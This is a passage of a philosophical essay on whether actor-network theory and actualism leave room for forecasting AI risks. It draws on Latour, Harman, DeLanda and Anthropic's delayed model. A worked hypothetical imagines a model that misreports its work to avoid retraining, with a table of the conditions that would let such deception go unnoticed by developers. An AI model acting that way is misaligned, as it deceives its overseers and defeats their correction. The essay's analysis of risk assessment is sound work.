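Latour's examples are the structure of DNA and the Eclipse MV/8000 computer. In 1985, a programmer at the Pasteur Institute in Paris could use both without questioning them. In 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick did not know whether DNA had two strands or three. In 1980, the engineers working on the computer could not get it to run reliably for more than a few seconds, and they feared it would fail like their previous machine. Latour wants the researcher to go back to these moments, when technical questions were still mixed up with deadlines, budgets and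 rivalries.

One advantage of going back to an unsettled dispute is that a researcher can record the participants' predictions before anyone knows the answer. When the chemist Linus Pauling proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA that was clearly wrong, Watson estimated that he and Crick had up to six weeks before Pauling returned to the problem. To make that estimate, he had to judge Pauling's reputation and a journal's publishing schedule as well as the chemistry.

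But Latour looks at unfinished work only in retrospect. He calls his scenes flashbacks, and he took them from Watson's 1968 memoir and Tracy Kidder's 1981 book about the computer. He already knew that DNA has two strands and that the computer worked, just as a historian can use archives to study a dispute as it stood before it was settled while knowing how it ended.

Latour also studied Aramis after the project was over. He conducted his interviews between December 1987 and November 1988, and in the original preface he describes the study as an autopsy. Yet in a preface for the German edition, *Aramis oder Die Liebe zur Technik*, Latour (2018) complains that people judge technology only by its final successes and failures, as if they knew animals only from fossils. Callon, too, knew how the story ended when he wrote his chapter on the electric car.

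Hindsight affects such accounts even when the writer is careful. In 1973 the electric car depended on hundreds of things, including batteries, subsidies, voters and the plans of oil companies. Callon could put the catalysts at the center because he knew they had failed. A sociologist visiting EDF at the time might have listed them too, but she would have had little reason to single them out. The electrochemists Renault hired knew far more about catalysts than she did, and they were still optimistic. So a convincing account of a failure is weak evidence that its author could have predicted it. A correct prediction, dated while the project was still running, would be better evidence.

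### An attempt on live projects

Latour had an opportunity to make such predictions in the late 1990s, when he was the scientific coordinator of PROTEE, a project funded by the European Commission to help companies and public agencies manage risky innovations in transport. Technicatome, the engineering company that coordinated the project, produced the *PROTEE Final Report* (1999), which draws heavily on the sociology of technology, including the research on Aramis.

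The procedure involves an innovator, who knows the project well and wants it to continue, and an evaluator, who knows little about it but has seen many others. The innovator describes the project, and the evaluator asks for a "risky description", which says who might oppose the project, what could go wrong and which parts are open to change. At their next meeting they compare the new description with the old one. The evaluator gives good marks if the description has become richer, if it treats opponents as reasonable people, and if the planned tests could show the innovator to be wrong. An unchanged description is a bad sign, and so is quick agreement among experts.

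The report distinguishes three levels of uncertainty. At the first, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. At the second, they can list the outcomes but have no basis for probabilities. At the third, they cannot list the outcomes. A common mistake is to treat the third level as if it were the first. The report's example is a team that worries about which soap to wash the Aramis cars with before anyone has got the electronic couplings to work.

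Someone using PROTEE would ask whether Carlsmith could list the possible outcomes well enough to put a probability on each of his six steps. If he could not, his percentages would be more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk.

PROTEE declines to predict whether an innovation will succeed. It says that the innovation's fate is unknown by definition, and that an evaluator can judge only how much the participants are likely to learn by continuing. This doesn't justify refusing to predict, because some projects can be more likely to succeed than others even when nobody knows for certain what will happen to a new ship or train. PROTEE seems to accept this when it says that a project which cannot describe its opponents "is as good as dead". Anyone could test that prediction by grading fifty projects and checking ten years later which had survived.

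As of 1999, most actor-network case studies were retrospective or covered projects that had been running for some time. The researchers concluded that one project, Technicatome's Commutor, should have ended much earlier, but admitted that this was not very enlightening because they already knew what had happened. The best trial involved a container transport project still at an early stage. After one meeting, its manager realized that his team had not identified its first customers or compared its design with the best existing technology. He asked for another meeting before construction of the prototype began.

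This is good evidence that the procedure can raise useful questions about a machine that nobody has built. It does not show whether the answers improved the project's chances, and the report says the method needed testing on live projects over a longer period. PROTEE came closer than either founding study to making a checkable claim in advance, but it did not predict what would happen to any particular machine.

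### What could the failure have told a forecaster?

By around 2010, Renault, whose engineers had done so much to discredit EDF's plan, was trying to create a French market for electric cars. The International Energy Agency put worldwide sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, at more than 17 million in 2024, over a fifth of all new cars.

In *Society in the Making*, Callon says that the EDF engineers' failure might prove short-lived, because nobody knows what the future holds. That would have been true whatever happened, so he deserves little credit for it as a prediction. His remark about the catalysts is more informative. If a cheap substitute for platinum could have rescued the project, one of the main obstacles was the lack of an affordable power source, and a forecaster in 1987 could have watched for one.

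She would have needed to watch more than catalysts. Most of today's battery cars use lithium-ion cells, which do not appear in Callon's account. He discusses lead batteries, zinc-air batteries and fuel cells because those were the options the engineers were arguing about. By following the actors closely, she would have learned that a successful battery had to give the average driver adequate performance at a bearable price, but not which chemistry would achieve this or when. EDF itself was too optimistic about the timing by decades.

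Electric cars also succeeded without much of the social change that EDF had expected. Its engineers thought the cars would spread as people lost interest in status, but manufacturers now sell many of them as fast and prestigious, which fits Bourdieu's view that people use goods to mark their status. EDF was right in the long run about the electric motor but largely wrong about what drivers would want, so asking only whether its forecast came true is misleading. A forecaster does better to separate the parts of a prediction and ask which of them depend on the others.

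Callon says that removing one element from a network makes the whole structure shift and change, but electric propulsion survived the loss of the fuel cells, the post-industrial consumers and the plan to turn Renault into a maker of car bodies. He could reply that today's electric car belongs to a different network and is therefore a different machine. That is a reasonable way to use the words, but it would make the 1970s case a study of why one plan for an electric car failed, with little bearing on the prospects of electric cars in general.

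Latour was similarly surprised. In the 2018 preface he writes that when he finished the book, nobody could have expected a technical change so much like Aramis thirty years later. Companies were developing self-driving cars that would collect passengers at home and take them wherever they wanted to go. The engineers of Aramis had tried to make a train as convenient as a car, whereas the new developers were making the car more like public transport. Latour credits the change largely to digital technology, which had made possible what was impossible at the time of Aramis. This fits the student's engineering explanation at least as well as it fits the claim that nobody loved the machine enough.

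Both cases resemble some AI forecasts more than others. EDF's electric car was an announced system with a rough date, and Aramis was a prepared system with money, staff and test equipment. A researcher could study OpenAI's planned automated researcher or Anthropic's next model in much the same way, and might learn which suppliers, regulators or technical results each one depends on. But the disputes over the electric car and Aramis were mainly about whether anyone could build them and whether the public would use them. The first two steps of Carlsmith's argument concern those questions. Its later steps concern how a system would behave once it was built and in use, a stage neither French machine reached.

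## Does a flat metaphysics leave room for abilities nothing has yet exercised?

In the later steps of his argument, Carlsmith attributes tendencies to AI systems that have had no chance to show them. A sociologist who uses actor-network theory only as a method doesn't have to judge such claims, but on some versions of the theory's metaphysics, nothing has a tendency that it isn't showing.

### Two strands of the ontological turn

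Scholars often speak of an "ontological turn" in science studies and anthropology around 2000. Researchers had mostly asked how different groups see or know the same world, but some began to ask whether people's practices help constitute what there is to know. In actor-network theory, the term refers to two rather different projects.

Annemarie Mol, a Dutch philosopher and anthropologist, and John Law developed an approach whose main claim is that people *enact* realities, meaning that they bring them about in practice and have to keep doing so. Mol's best-known example is atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, in a Dutch hospital. In the consulting room, the disease is a pain that stops a patient after a short walk. In the pathology department, it is a thickened artery wall under a microscope. The two do not always match, since a patient with badly narrowed arteries may have no complaints.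 Mol described several versions of the disease rather than one disease seen from two angles. The staff had to coordinate these versions through files, meetings and treatment decisions.

Someone could study a company's next AI model in this way. The safety team may treat it as a list of hazards and the finance department as next year's revenue, and managers have to reconcile the two. Such a study would not show how the finished model would behave, but it would not rule out unused abilities either. Law even assumes that reality exceeds what any practice captures, and he calls this excess "a set of undecided potentialities", a phrase that Latour quotes in *Reassembling the Social*. But calling a glass fragile means that it already has a definite tendency to break, so fragility is not undecided in this sense.

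The other project is a general metaphysics, which Latour (1988) set out in *The Pasteurization of France* as a series of numbered propositions called "Irreductions". The French original appeared in 1984, about twenty years before *Reassembling the Social*, his introduction to the method, so his ontology was not a later addition to a modest method. The first half of the book is a history of Pasteur's campaign against microbes, and Latour wrote that the history and the metaphysics should stand or fall together.

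In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) warned that science studies had no single coherent metaphysics and that most of his colleagues disagreed with his portrayal of the field. A researcher can follow actors, or study practices as Mol does, without accepting anything in "Irreductions".

### Possibilities have a price

"Irreductions" grew out of Latour's impatience with people who explain everything by one supposedly basic thing, such as God, the economy or a set of axioms. He recalls stopping on the road from Dijon to Gray at the end of winter 1972, after "an overdose of reductionism". He decided that nothing is, by itself, either reducible or irreducible to anything else. People may explain one thing by another, but they have to work to connect the two, and they may fail.

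Latour's rejection of potentiality starts from his definition of the real as whatever resists trials. Some things resist for longer than others, so he replaces the sharp line between the real and the possible with degrees of resistance.

Latour then argues that an actor becomes stronger only by associating with others. A prince, for instance, needs soldiers, tax collectors and messengers. He borrows their strength, and they may desert him. If he calls himself powerful while they are asleep, he is counting their strength as his own. Latour thinks the idea of potency comes from this confusion between an actor and its allies.

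It follows that nobody possesses power. If the prince has power only potentially, he does not have it yet, and when he exercises it, his allies are doing the acting. Latour compares the sociologist's notion of "power" to the "dormitive virtue" of the poppy, a joke from Molière in which a medical candidate explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Latour treats possibilities in the same way. He says that people who talk about what is possible forget "the cost of transport". Someone has to produce a possibility, which is as expensive and as local as making lasers or special steels. He mentions consultants who went bankrupt because they produced more possibilities than they could sell. He also applies the point to geometry, where teachers say that Euclid's axioms already contain all the theorems. Latour replies that nobody has ever derived the whole of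 geometry from those axioms alone. Saying that a theorem was in the axioms all along hides the work of deriving it.

This is a good account of princes and consultants, but Latour uses "possibility" to mean two things. A consultant's scenario is a possibility that somebody has described, and describing it takes time and wages. Whether the events in the scenario could happen is a separate question, and the answer would be the same if nobody had paid for the report.

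The special steel is an awkward example for Latour. A builder pays extra for it because it will hold a load that would buckle ordinary steel, so she is paying for an ability that her beams have not yet exercised. Latour could answer that the steel's reputation comes from the manufacturer's trials on samples. But testers often break the samples, and the builder wants to know whether her own untested beams will hold.

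### The resting builder

Harman takes the word "actualism" from the philosophers Roy Bhaskar and Manuel DeLanda, who used it as a criticism. On his reading of "Irreductions", an actor's identity at a given moment includes everything it is doing and all its relations, so when those change, it is strictly speaking a new actor. A dog that people call the same over many years is then a series of closely related successors.

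Harman compares this position with that of the Megarians, a school of ancient Greek philosophers. According to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, they held that a thing can do something only while it is doing it, so a house-builder who has stopped for the night is unable to build. Aristotle thought this was absurd. The builder goes back to work in the morning without learning his trade again, so the Megarians have to explain how he lost the skill and how he recovered it. They would also have to say that honey is not sweet unless someone is tasting it, and that a person who is sitting down can never get up, because anyone who is not standing is unable to stand.

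Harman suggests Latour might reply that the builder can build when he joins with other actors, which would include his bricks and tools. These links lapse when he stops work, and he has no building power stored inside him while he rests. In the same way, a person stands up through a chain of events involving nerves, muscles and a floor hard enough to push against.

The reply is right that skills depend on other things, since a builder without bricks builds nothing. But if a builder and an accountant are both asleep, and each gets the same bricks and tools in the morning, only the builder is likely to put up a wall that stays up. Something about him while he slept, presumably in his brain and muscles, accounts for this.

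A relaxed actualist could say that the builder's training has left actual marks on his body, which are there all night, and that no further thing called an ability is needed. This would nearly be enough for a forecaster, who can use the marks the builder has tonight to predict what he will do tomorrow. A strict actualist, however, holds that a thing is only what it now does and relates to. It is hard to see how she could say what those marks have to do with building until the builder picks up a brick.

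### Joliot and the bomb

Harman defends Latour's rejection of potentiality with the example of Frédéric Joliot, a French physicist who was working towards a nuclear chain reaction in 1939 and is the subject of a chapter in Latour's *Pandora's Hope*. Harman says that calling Joliot the potential father of the atomic bomb makes no sense except as a figure of speech.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, helped bring together uranium, plutonium, metallurgists, security guards, loyalty oaths and government money. Joliot would have had to do the same to become the bomb's father. In Harman's view, the bomb was not already present in dormant form in any of these things, or in Oppenheimer, who got the job largely by accident. Calling Joliot its potential father credits him in advance with an outcome that depended on many people and materials he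 never had.

This objection is fair when applied to a hero's story told backward from its outcome. Several other physicists were about as well placed as Joliot in 1939, and it would be silly to call them all potential fathers. But the objection is much weaker when applied to a claim about uranium.

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might soon be possible and could conceivably lead to extremely powerful bombs. Nobody had yet built such a bomb or produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The letter cited Joliot's work as part of the evidence. He and others had found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and these could split other nuclei.

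Einstein and Szilard were right about what uranium could do, years before anyone had built a bomb. They were less reliable about the assembled bomb, which they thought might be too heavy to carry by air. A follower of Latour who read their letter in 1939 could sensibly have asked what the work would cost, which turned out to be about two billion dollars. But the high cost did not make the warning premature, because a government would want to know what uranium could do before deciding whether to spend the money.

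### Why would anything change?

Harman agrees with Latour about potentials but not about relations. He argues that if a thing were only its present relations, nothing about it would explain how it enters new ones. He imagines giving up his professorship in Cairo to become a carpenter in Iowa. The Cairo professor no longer exists after the move, so whoever takes up carpentry must never have been just a Cairo professor. He also imagines hundreds of new people looking at a house from new angles. The relations multiply, but there is still only one house, and the house itself, rather than anyone's view of it, keeps out the wind.

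Harman concludes that there is more to a thing than its relations, but he insists this surplus is fully actual. He objects to potentials because people define them by what they might bring about later, as when they call an acorn a potential oak. He thinks the acorn must already be something in its own right. So the actualism he says he defends is narrower than the view he finds in Latour.

It is unclear how much this would help a forecaster. Harman also holds that the surplus withdraws from every encounter, so nobody can get at it directly. The surplus may explain how a sitting man is able to stand, but it gives no indication of whether he is likely to.

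Latour responded publicly to an early version of Harman's argument. John Hartmann's *Book Review* of Harman's study reports two of Latour's concerns. Latour asked whether anyone could legitimately draw a metaphysics from a set of empirical investigations, since he had followed his subjects wherever they led. He also thought it unfair to say that he reduced things to their relations. He argued that translation presupposes that each object has an "irreducible singularity", because there has to be something to translate.

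The first concern is reasonable about Latour's case studies but does not cover "Irreductions", which he wrote as general philosophy. The second is a large concession, because if a speed bump has something of its own to translate, that might include its hardness on a night when no cars pass. Hartmann doubts that Latour can consistently say this, given his more radical statements about relative existence, the idea that a thing exists more or less at different times and places.

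Hartmann also finds it odd that neither man discusses C. S. Peirce, the philosopher who described abduction, because Peirce later criticized his own early position on much the same grounds. In 1878 Peirce had imagined a diamond that formed inside a cushion of soft cotton and burned up before anything pressed against it. He thought then that calling it hard or soft was merely a matter of wording. By 1905 he considered this a mistake, because the diamond had the other properties of diamonds, which go together with hardness, so it really would have resisted a scratch.

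Peirce's later view suits a forecaster well. On that view, a claim about what something would do can be true even if nobody ever tests it, and evidence for it can come from other things of the same kind. Diamonds are an easy case because they are so much alike. With AI systems, a forecaster also has to show that tests on one system are evidence about another.

### The reserve that Latour added later

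Latour himself seems to have wanted some kind of reserve in his later work. Near the end of *Reassembling the Social*, he introduces *plasma*, his word for everything that nobody has yet connected, measured or organized. If the social world he has described so far took up as much room as the London Underground, he suggests, plasma would be the rest of the city, including its buildings, plants, cats and weather.

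Latour uses plasma to account for sudden changes, such as a fierce army disappearing in a week, the Soviet empire collapsing in a few months, or a company deep in debt reporting a massive profit within a year. He argues that even solid institutions rely on a vast number of ingredients that no one has counted.

Latour's vocabulary is surprising after "Irreductions". He asks how political action would be possible if it could not draw on "the potentials lying in wait", and he refers to masses of "hidden potentialities". Harman takes this as a sign that Latour had seen the difficulty about change. On a more modest reading, Latour was describing researchers' ignorance, and the uncounted ingredients are ordinary things that nobody has examined. Whatever contaminated the catalysts in EDF's fuel cells, for example, would have been part of the plasma until it ruined them. Latour supports this reading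 when he says that plasma is unknown rather than hidden. But he also calls it a reserve that every action needs, which suggests that it is more than a collection of unexamined things.

Plasma cannot serve as a disposition on either reading. A disposition such as fragility belongs to a glass but not to the steel bowl next to it, whereas plasma does not belong to any one thing. It therefore gives us no way to distinguish an AI model that is likely to deceive people from one that is not. Like Latour's chains of mediators, it is a reason to expect surprises from both, but a risk assessor has to decide which dangers deserve the most attention.

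### Flat ontologies with powers

DeLanda's flat metaphysics leaves room for unexercised abilities. It includes only individual things, such as a person, a city or a market, which differ in size and lifespan but are equally real. He also distinguishes a thing's properties from its capacities. In a passage quoted in *Assemblage theory as heuristic* (2016), he says that capacities depend on a thing's properties but cannot be reduced to them, because they also involve the properties of whatever it interacts with.

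A kitchen knife is sharp even while it lies in a drawer. Its capacity to cut depends on both its sharpness and the material it meets, since it can cut bread but not granite. This preserves Latour's point that nothing acts alone. But the knife has the capacity to cut bread even if there is no bread in the house and nobody ever opens the drawer.

The blog post *Ontological Commitments* (2013) gives extracts from a short essay in which DeLanda sets out the disagreement. Empiricists, he says, accept that directly observable things exist independently of the mind, but treat electrons, viruses and causal capacities as useful theoretical constructs. Realists believe that many unobserved things exist too. Latour does not fit neatly on either side, because he accepts viruses on indirect evidence but in "Irreductions" is much less willing to accept capacities.

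The blogger who posted the extracts likes the essay but objects to what DeLanda calls the "virtual", his term for what is real but not in use. The blogger thinks that capacities arise when actual things with definite properties meet, and are not potentials hidden inside them. But *Ontological Commitments* accepts the word "virtual" if it means what existing things could bring about but have not yet. The remaining difference matters little to a forecaster, because both views allow an engineer to say that a bridge would collapse under a load nobody has put on it.

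The American philosopher Levi Bryant gives powers an even larger role. He treats an object as an organized system of powers and its qualities as things it does, so he would rather say that a mug "blues" than that it is blue. He argues against Latour that if things had no capacity for change, new things would have to come from nothing.

Bryant also answers Harman's complaint about acorns. Following the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, he says that a power need not resemble what it produces, so a thing with a power does not already contain a miniature of the result. Genes, for example, help determine the color of a person's eyes but do not have eyes or a color.

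Harman also objects that hidden powers do work that objects ought to do themselves. This objection works well against someone who, like Molière's candidate, explains a deception only by "a power to deceive", but it is weaker against someone who says which features of a system produce the behavior and in what circumstances.

In *Metaphysical Primitives*, Kleinherenbrink (2020) asks whether the powers that define things can alone account for similarity and change. Bryant thinks they can, while DeLanda thinks structured spaces of possibilities are also needed. The question about similarity matters for forecasts about a whole class of systems. Carlsmith assumes that AI planners built by different people would share a tendency to seek power, and he has to explain why.

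Another blog post, *David Roden on Assemblages and Emergence* (2011), presents the philosopher David Roden's view that a flat ontology needs an account of how complex things get their powers. These powers must come from the things' parts but also be more than the sum of what the parts do. Under such an ontology, artificial kinds of thing have the same standing as natural ones, so a computer program's abilities could be as real as a tiger's.

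A flat metaphysics can therefore leave room for unexercised abilities. DeLanda and Bryant accept that everything exists on one level, yet hold that things can do more than they are doing. The obstacle is actualism, and especially the identification of a thing with its present effects and relations. A researcher can give that up and still treat people and machines alike, and still ask who supplied the resources that made something possible.

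Actualism also doesn't support the view that AI will be safe. If a strict actualist cannot say that an untrained model would have a tendency to deceive, she cannot say that it would have a tendency to be honest either. She also hasn't shown that it will never deceive anyone, because she objects only to claims about what a thing already has the power to do, not to predictions about what will happen.

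### One claim in two versions

Suppose a company is preparing a new AI model, and someone warns that "the next model could deceive its developers". A risk assessor could rewrite the warning as a claim about a disposition, such as "Once trained, the model would tend to misreport its own work whenever an honest report would lead the developers to retrain it."

This version names a behavior and the circumstances that would bring it out. The assessor can ask how often the model would misreport, which parts of its training would cause this, and whether a different kind of training would prevent it. She can also ask about circumstances nobody has tried. The claim could be true of a model that never deceives anyone because the occasion never arises, just as a fragile glass can last a hundred years. But dispositions are easy to assert. If she cannot describe the circumstances or give any grounds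 for expecting the behavior, she has said little more than that the model could deceive because it has the power to.

She could also rewrite the warning in the spirit of "Irreductions", as a claim about what would have to come together and at what cost. For this imaginary company, the list might look like this:

| What the deception would need | Who would pay for it, and why |
|---|---|
| A model that can predict what its developers will believe | The company, because customers want a model that understands people |
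| Training that rewards reports for looking good | The company, because it is cheaper to judge a report than to check the work |
| Permission to write the records that developers rely on | The company, because this saves staff time |
| Developers who do not compare the records with anything else | Nobody, because it is the checking that costs money |

This version lets the assessor ask which items are already in place, who could remove one, and which would be easiest to remove. It also includes the developers, because a deception needs people who believe it. An assessor who thinks only about the model's tendencies could easily overlook the developers' working habits.

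Asking what a possibility would take to realize can also change her view of the danger. The atomic bomb needed an enormous effort directed at making a bomb. In this example, the company would buy almost everything on the list for ordinary commercial reasons, and it would save money on the last item. So it is not necessarily reassuring that possibilities take effort and money to realize.

But the second version leaves out some differences between models. Two finished models could have the same permissions, the same busy developers and the same spotless record, even though only one of them would lie if it had the occasion. A strict actualist cannot state this difference before the occasion comes. She could point to the different numbers that training has left inside the two models, since those numbers are actual, but the assessor is interested in them because of what they would lead each model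 to do.

The assessor would have the same trouble judging a safeguard. If the company pays for independent checks and the model never misreports anything, the checks may have deterred a model that would otherwise have lied, or the model may have been honest even without them. The record could be the same in both cases. To decide whether the checks were worth the money, she has to estimate what the model would have done without them, and that estimate is a claim about the model's disposition.

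Even the list in the table depends on such claims. The assessor needs some version of the first claim to write the second. She includes permission to write records and leaves out the color of the office walls because she already has a view about what a model with that permission would tend to do.

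## Can a planned AI system already exist to some degree?

Anthropic has not started training its next model, but it has already moved staff, changed a schedule and adopted a rule that will apply to the model. Latour held that a thing exists to a greater or lesser degree, depending on what is associated with it at a given time and place. He called this idea *relative existence*. If he is right, a risk assessor can say that the next model already exists to some degree.

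Latour developed the idea that things can exist to a degree in *On the Partial Existence of Existing and Non-existing Objects* (2000) and revised the essay for *Pandora's Hope*. He was writing about scientific facts and the past, so applying the idea to unbuilt machines stretches it.

### The pharaoh and the bacillus

The essay opens in 1976, when the mummy of Ramses II arrived in Paris and doctors examined it. *Paris-Match* announced that French scientists had come to the rescue of a king who fell ill three thousand years after his death. According to a footnote, the illness was a fungus on the mummy, but Latour supposes for the sake of argument that the doctors proved Ramses had died of tuberculosis. He then asks why people so easily believe that a bacillus Robert Koch discovered in 1882 killed a pharaoh, when nobody would believe that a machine gun did.

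Latour argues that the tuberculosis bacillus can be extended back to ancient Egypt, but only if people do the work of extending it. In the case of Ramses II, the French had to fly in the mummy, X-ray its lungs and sterilize its bones with cobalt 60. Latour contrasts his view with those of two kinds of historian. A very strict one would say only that French doctors began to interpret the death as tuberculosis in 1976, and that the cause as the Egyptians understood it is lost. A more relaxed one would say that the bacillus was there all along and Koch merely found it. Latour adds that extending a fact into the past, into the future or to a distant place may take the same kind of work.

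Latour is right that it takes work to find out how a king died. But researchers have since tested many Egyptian mummies for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria and found it in only some. They did the same laboratory work on all of them, so that work does not explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that some of these people had tuberculosis. The money the doctors spent in 1976 paid for finding something out and did not make anything happen in ancient Egypt.

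### Pasteur, Pouchet and the diagram

Latour's main case is a dispute of the 1860s over spontaneous generation, the idea that living things can arise without living parents. Europe had no refrigerators, so anyone could apparently watch this happen in the kitchen. Félix-Archimède Pouchet, a naturalist in Rouen, defended the idea. Pasteur, in Paris, boiled liquids in flasks with long curved necks, which let in air but trapped dust. Nothing grew in them, and he concluded that the life in other people's flasks came from germs carried by the air.

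Latour asks historians to give up the words "always", "everywhere", "never" and "nowhere", which underlie the usual verdict that airborne germs had always been everywhere and that spontaneous generation had never happened anywhere. He asks them to record instead what Pasteur's and Pouchet's claims each linked together at a given date, and he does this with a two-dimensional diagram.

The horizontal dimension, *association* (AND), shows how many people and things hold together. The vertical dimension, *substitution* (OR), shows what had to be replaced. Suppose a project starts with A, B and C, and its backers then recruit D and E. On Latour's definition, the longer list makes the project more real. To win over F, however, the backers have to drop A, B, C and D and bring in G, which leaves E, F and G. If some of the letters keep turning up together, people begin to treat them as one thing and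 name it. Latour calls such a group an *institution*.

Pouchet at first drew on everyday experience, his skill at observing eggs, the natural history museum in Rouen, Protestant theology, republican politics and a theory that life on Earth had been created several times. The Academy of Sciences appointed a commission to settle the dispute. He would have had to adopt Pasteur's laboratory methods to satisfy the commission. He withdrew and lost the Academy's support. He gained support from newspapers opposed to Napoleon III, but he could not keep his old and new supporters together.

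Pasteur's list included his laboratory, the Academy, and brewers and other businesses that relied on fermentation. He was learning to grow each ferment separately. If life could appear in his flasks by itself, he could never keep a culture pure, and the brewers would have no reason to prefer his methods to their own. His list therefore depended on Pouchet being wrong. Over time it grew to include textbooks, medical training and pasteurized milk.

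Latour insists that such a list must be maintained. He repeated the experiments in 1992 with the historian Simon Schaffer, and reports that life still appears in the flasks of a poor experimenter like himself. Microbiologists would call this contamination, and Latour accepts that no journal would publish a paper using it to defend Pouchet. But if a whole generation forgot how to keep a culture clean, he says, it would again be hard to tell whether Pasteur or Pouchet had won.

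The diagram records well who joined which side, but is a poor guide to what would grow in a flask. Pouchet used infusions of hay. In the 1870s, Ferdinand Cohn and John Tyndall showed that hay carries bacteria whose spores can survive boiling, so careless work probably didn't cause all the growth in Pouchet's flasks. Pasteur, who had mostly used other liquids, never repeated Pouchet's experiments. Neither man had heat-resistant spores on his list in 1864. Anyone predicting what would grow in a boiled hay infusion needed to know about them, however many allies Pasteur had.

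### Two versions of a year

In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour adds that every year has one version that people lived and others that people reconstruct later. In the 1864 of 1864, spontaneous generation is generally accepted. The 1864 of 1865 also contains a fierce dispute about it, and the 1864 of 1866 contains Pasteur's victory. (The dates are schematic, since Pasteur and Pouchet had been arguing for several years.) The 1864 of 1998 contains the work of modern historians, and perhaps some credit for Pouchet as a forerunner of research on the origin of life.

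Latour uses this to explain how Pasteur could produce airborne germs in 1864 and still say that they had been there all along. Once Pasteur had his theory, he reinterpreted earlier failures, concluding that brewers whose beer had spoiled had unknowingly let stray ferments into their vats. Latour thinks that no cause ran backwards in time, because Pasteur added a layer to the brewers' past without sending anything back to them.

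Latour's column for a year starts with the year itself and adds layers from later years. Applying the scheme to the future means adding layers from earlier years too. In this sense, a 2030 of 2026 already exists, made of building plans, contracts, budgets and forecasts. It may differ a great deal from the 2030 of 2030. The 1990 that EDF's engineers put together in the early 1970s had cheap fuel cells, which were missing from the 1990 of 1990.

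The early layers differ from the late ones in more than timing, because people can only investigate a past year but can also help shape a future one. A historian who reconstructs 1864 can check her account against letters and notebooks that survive from that year, but she cannot change what happened in it. A planner in 2026 has nothing from 2030 to check her account against, but she can help decide what that year will be like by signing a contract for a data center.

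Latour's remark about "the same kind of work" hides this difference. But when he wrote about extending a fact into the future, he meant that someone has to keep training bacteriologists if Koch's bacillus is to remain a fact. He was not thinking of new machines. For machines that engineers are still trying to build, he used the word "project", which he regarded as a distinct state from that of a finished object.

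A forecaster also needs to identify wrong predictions, and the scheme provides no way to do that. Latour would keep both versions of 1990 as layers of the same column, but EDF's investors would have wanted to know that the first version was wrong.

### Anthropic's next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. One such choice was to delay pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that no security or safety incident prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining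 and inference (running a finished model) to alignment and related work.

Someone using Latour's two dimensions could describe the model as follows.

| Part of the project | What people have already done | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | Anthropic moved it from November to January | "At least" six weeks leaves room for a later date |
| Staff | The company moved more than 100 people to alignment and related work | It could move them back, or add others |
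| Security | The company is improving the protection of model weights, the numbers that training produces | The methods, and how strong an attacker they have to stop |
| Use after training | The company has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one | The wait is an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days |
| The trained model | Nothing | Everything |

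The table is a useful record, but it does not give a degree of existence. It is not even clear whether the delay made the model more or less real. The project lost a start date and some of the people who might have trained the model, but it gained security work, alignment work and much management attention. Latour measures reality partly by the length of the list, and he has no rule for how much each item should count. Someone who thinks pretraining staff matter most will say the model became less real in November, while someone who thinks it could not have gone ahead without better security will say it became more real.

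It can also be hard to say which project the list belongs to. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release a model called Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. It then removed the wording from its website and never released a model with that name, but in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4. One could say that the first project ceased to exist, or that it survived with a new name and many new parts. The choice matters to a forecaster, who has to decide whether what she knew about Claude 3.5 Opus is still evidence about Claude Opus 4.

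### What did the delay change?

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much such a delay changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's computer model gives a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

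The two figures are compatible because six weeks is the delay to one training run, and research and development continue in the meantime. The group defines its milestones by what an AI system can do, such as fully automating AI research, regardless of which model does it. If the next model starts late, some of the progress can come from elsewhere.

In terms of Latour's second dimension, a start in November turned out to be easy to replace on the way to dangerous capabilities, though it mattered a good deal to Anthropic's market position. The 14-day wait looks less impressive than a six-week delay, but Lifland expects it to matter more if the company keeps it up while AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

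Such estimates depend on assumptions about how fast research speeds up once AI does more of it, and Lifland says the estimates for a longer wait of 60 to 90 days are highly uncertain. But a list of the model's associations would show only that the start date had changed, not whether the change mattered.

### A superintelligence on paper

A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, has no start date that a company could postpone, but people still calculate when it will arrive. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are not longer in their calculation because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

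Many people have also acted on the prospect of AI that improves itself very quickly. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. In a comment on the statement, the researcher Ilya Sutskever refers to "the coming intelligence explosion".

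If existence depended only on the number of associations, this superintelligence might already exist more than Anthropic's next model does, because it has attracted books, computer models, policy proposals and thousands of worried people over several decades. That would be strange, since Anthropic could begin training its model next month and nobody knows how to build the superintelligence.

Latour anticipates this kind of complaint. He admits that his definition seems to put unicorns, Popeye and Ramses II on the same footing. He answers that each has its own pattern of associations, and that people can judge how real something is by how long the pattern is and how well it holds up when circumstances change. Popeye, for example, is associated with cartoonists but, unlike Ramses II, not with a mummy. This is a reasonable way to tell the two apart, but it relies on the kinds of associations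 they have. A superintelligence also differs from the next model in its kinds of associations, and calling it "less real" adds little to saying that these are mostly arguments and calculations.

### Is this only attention and money?

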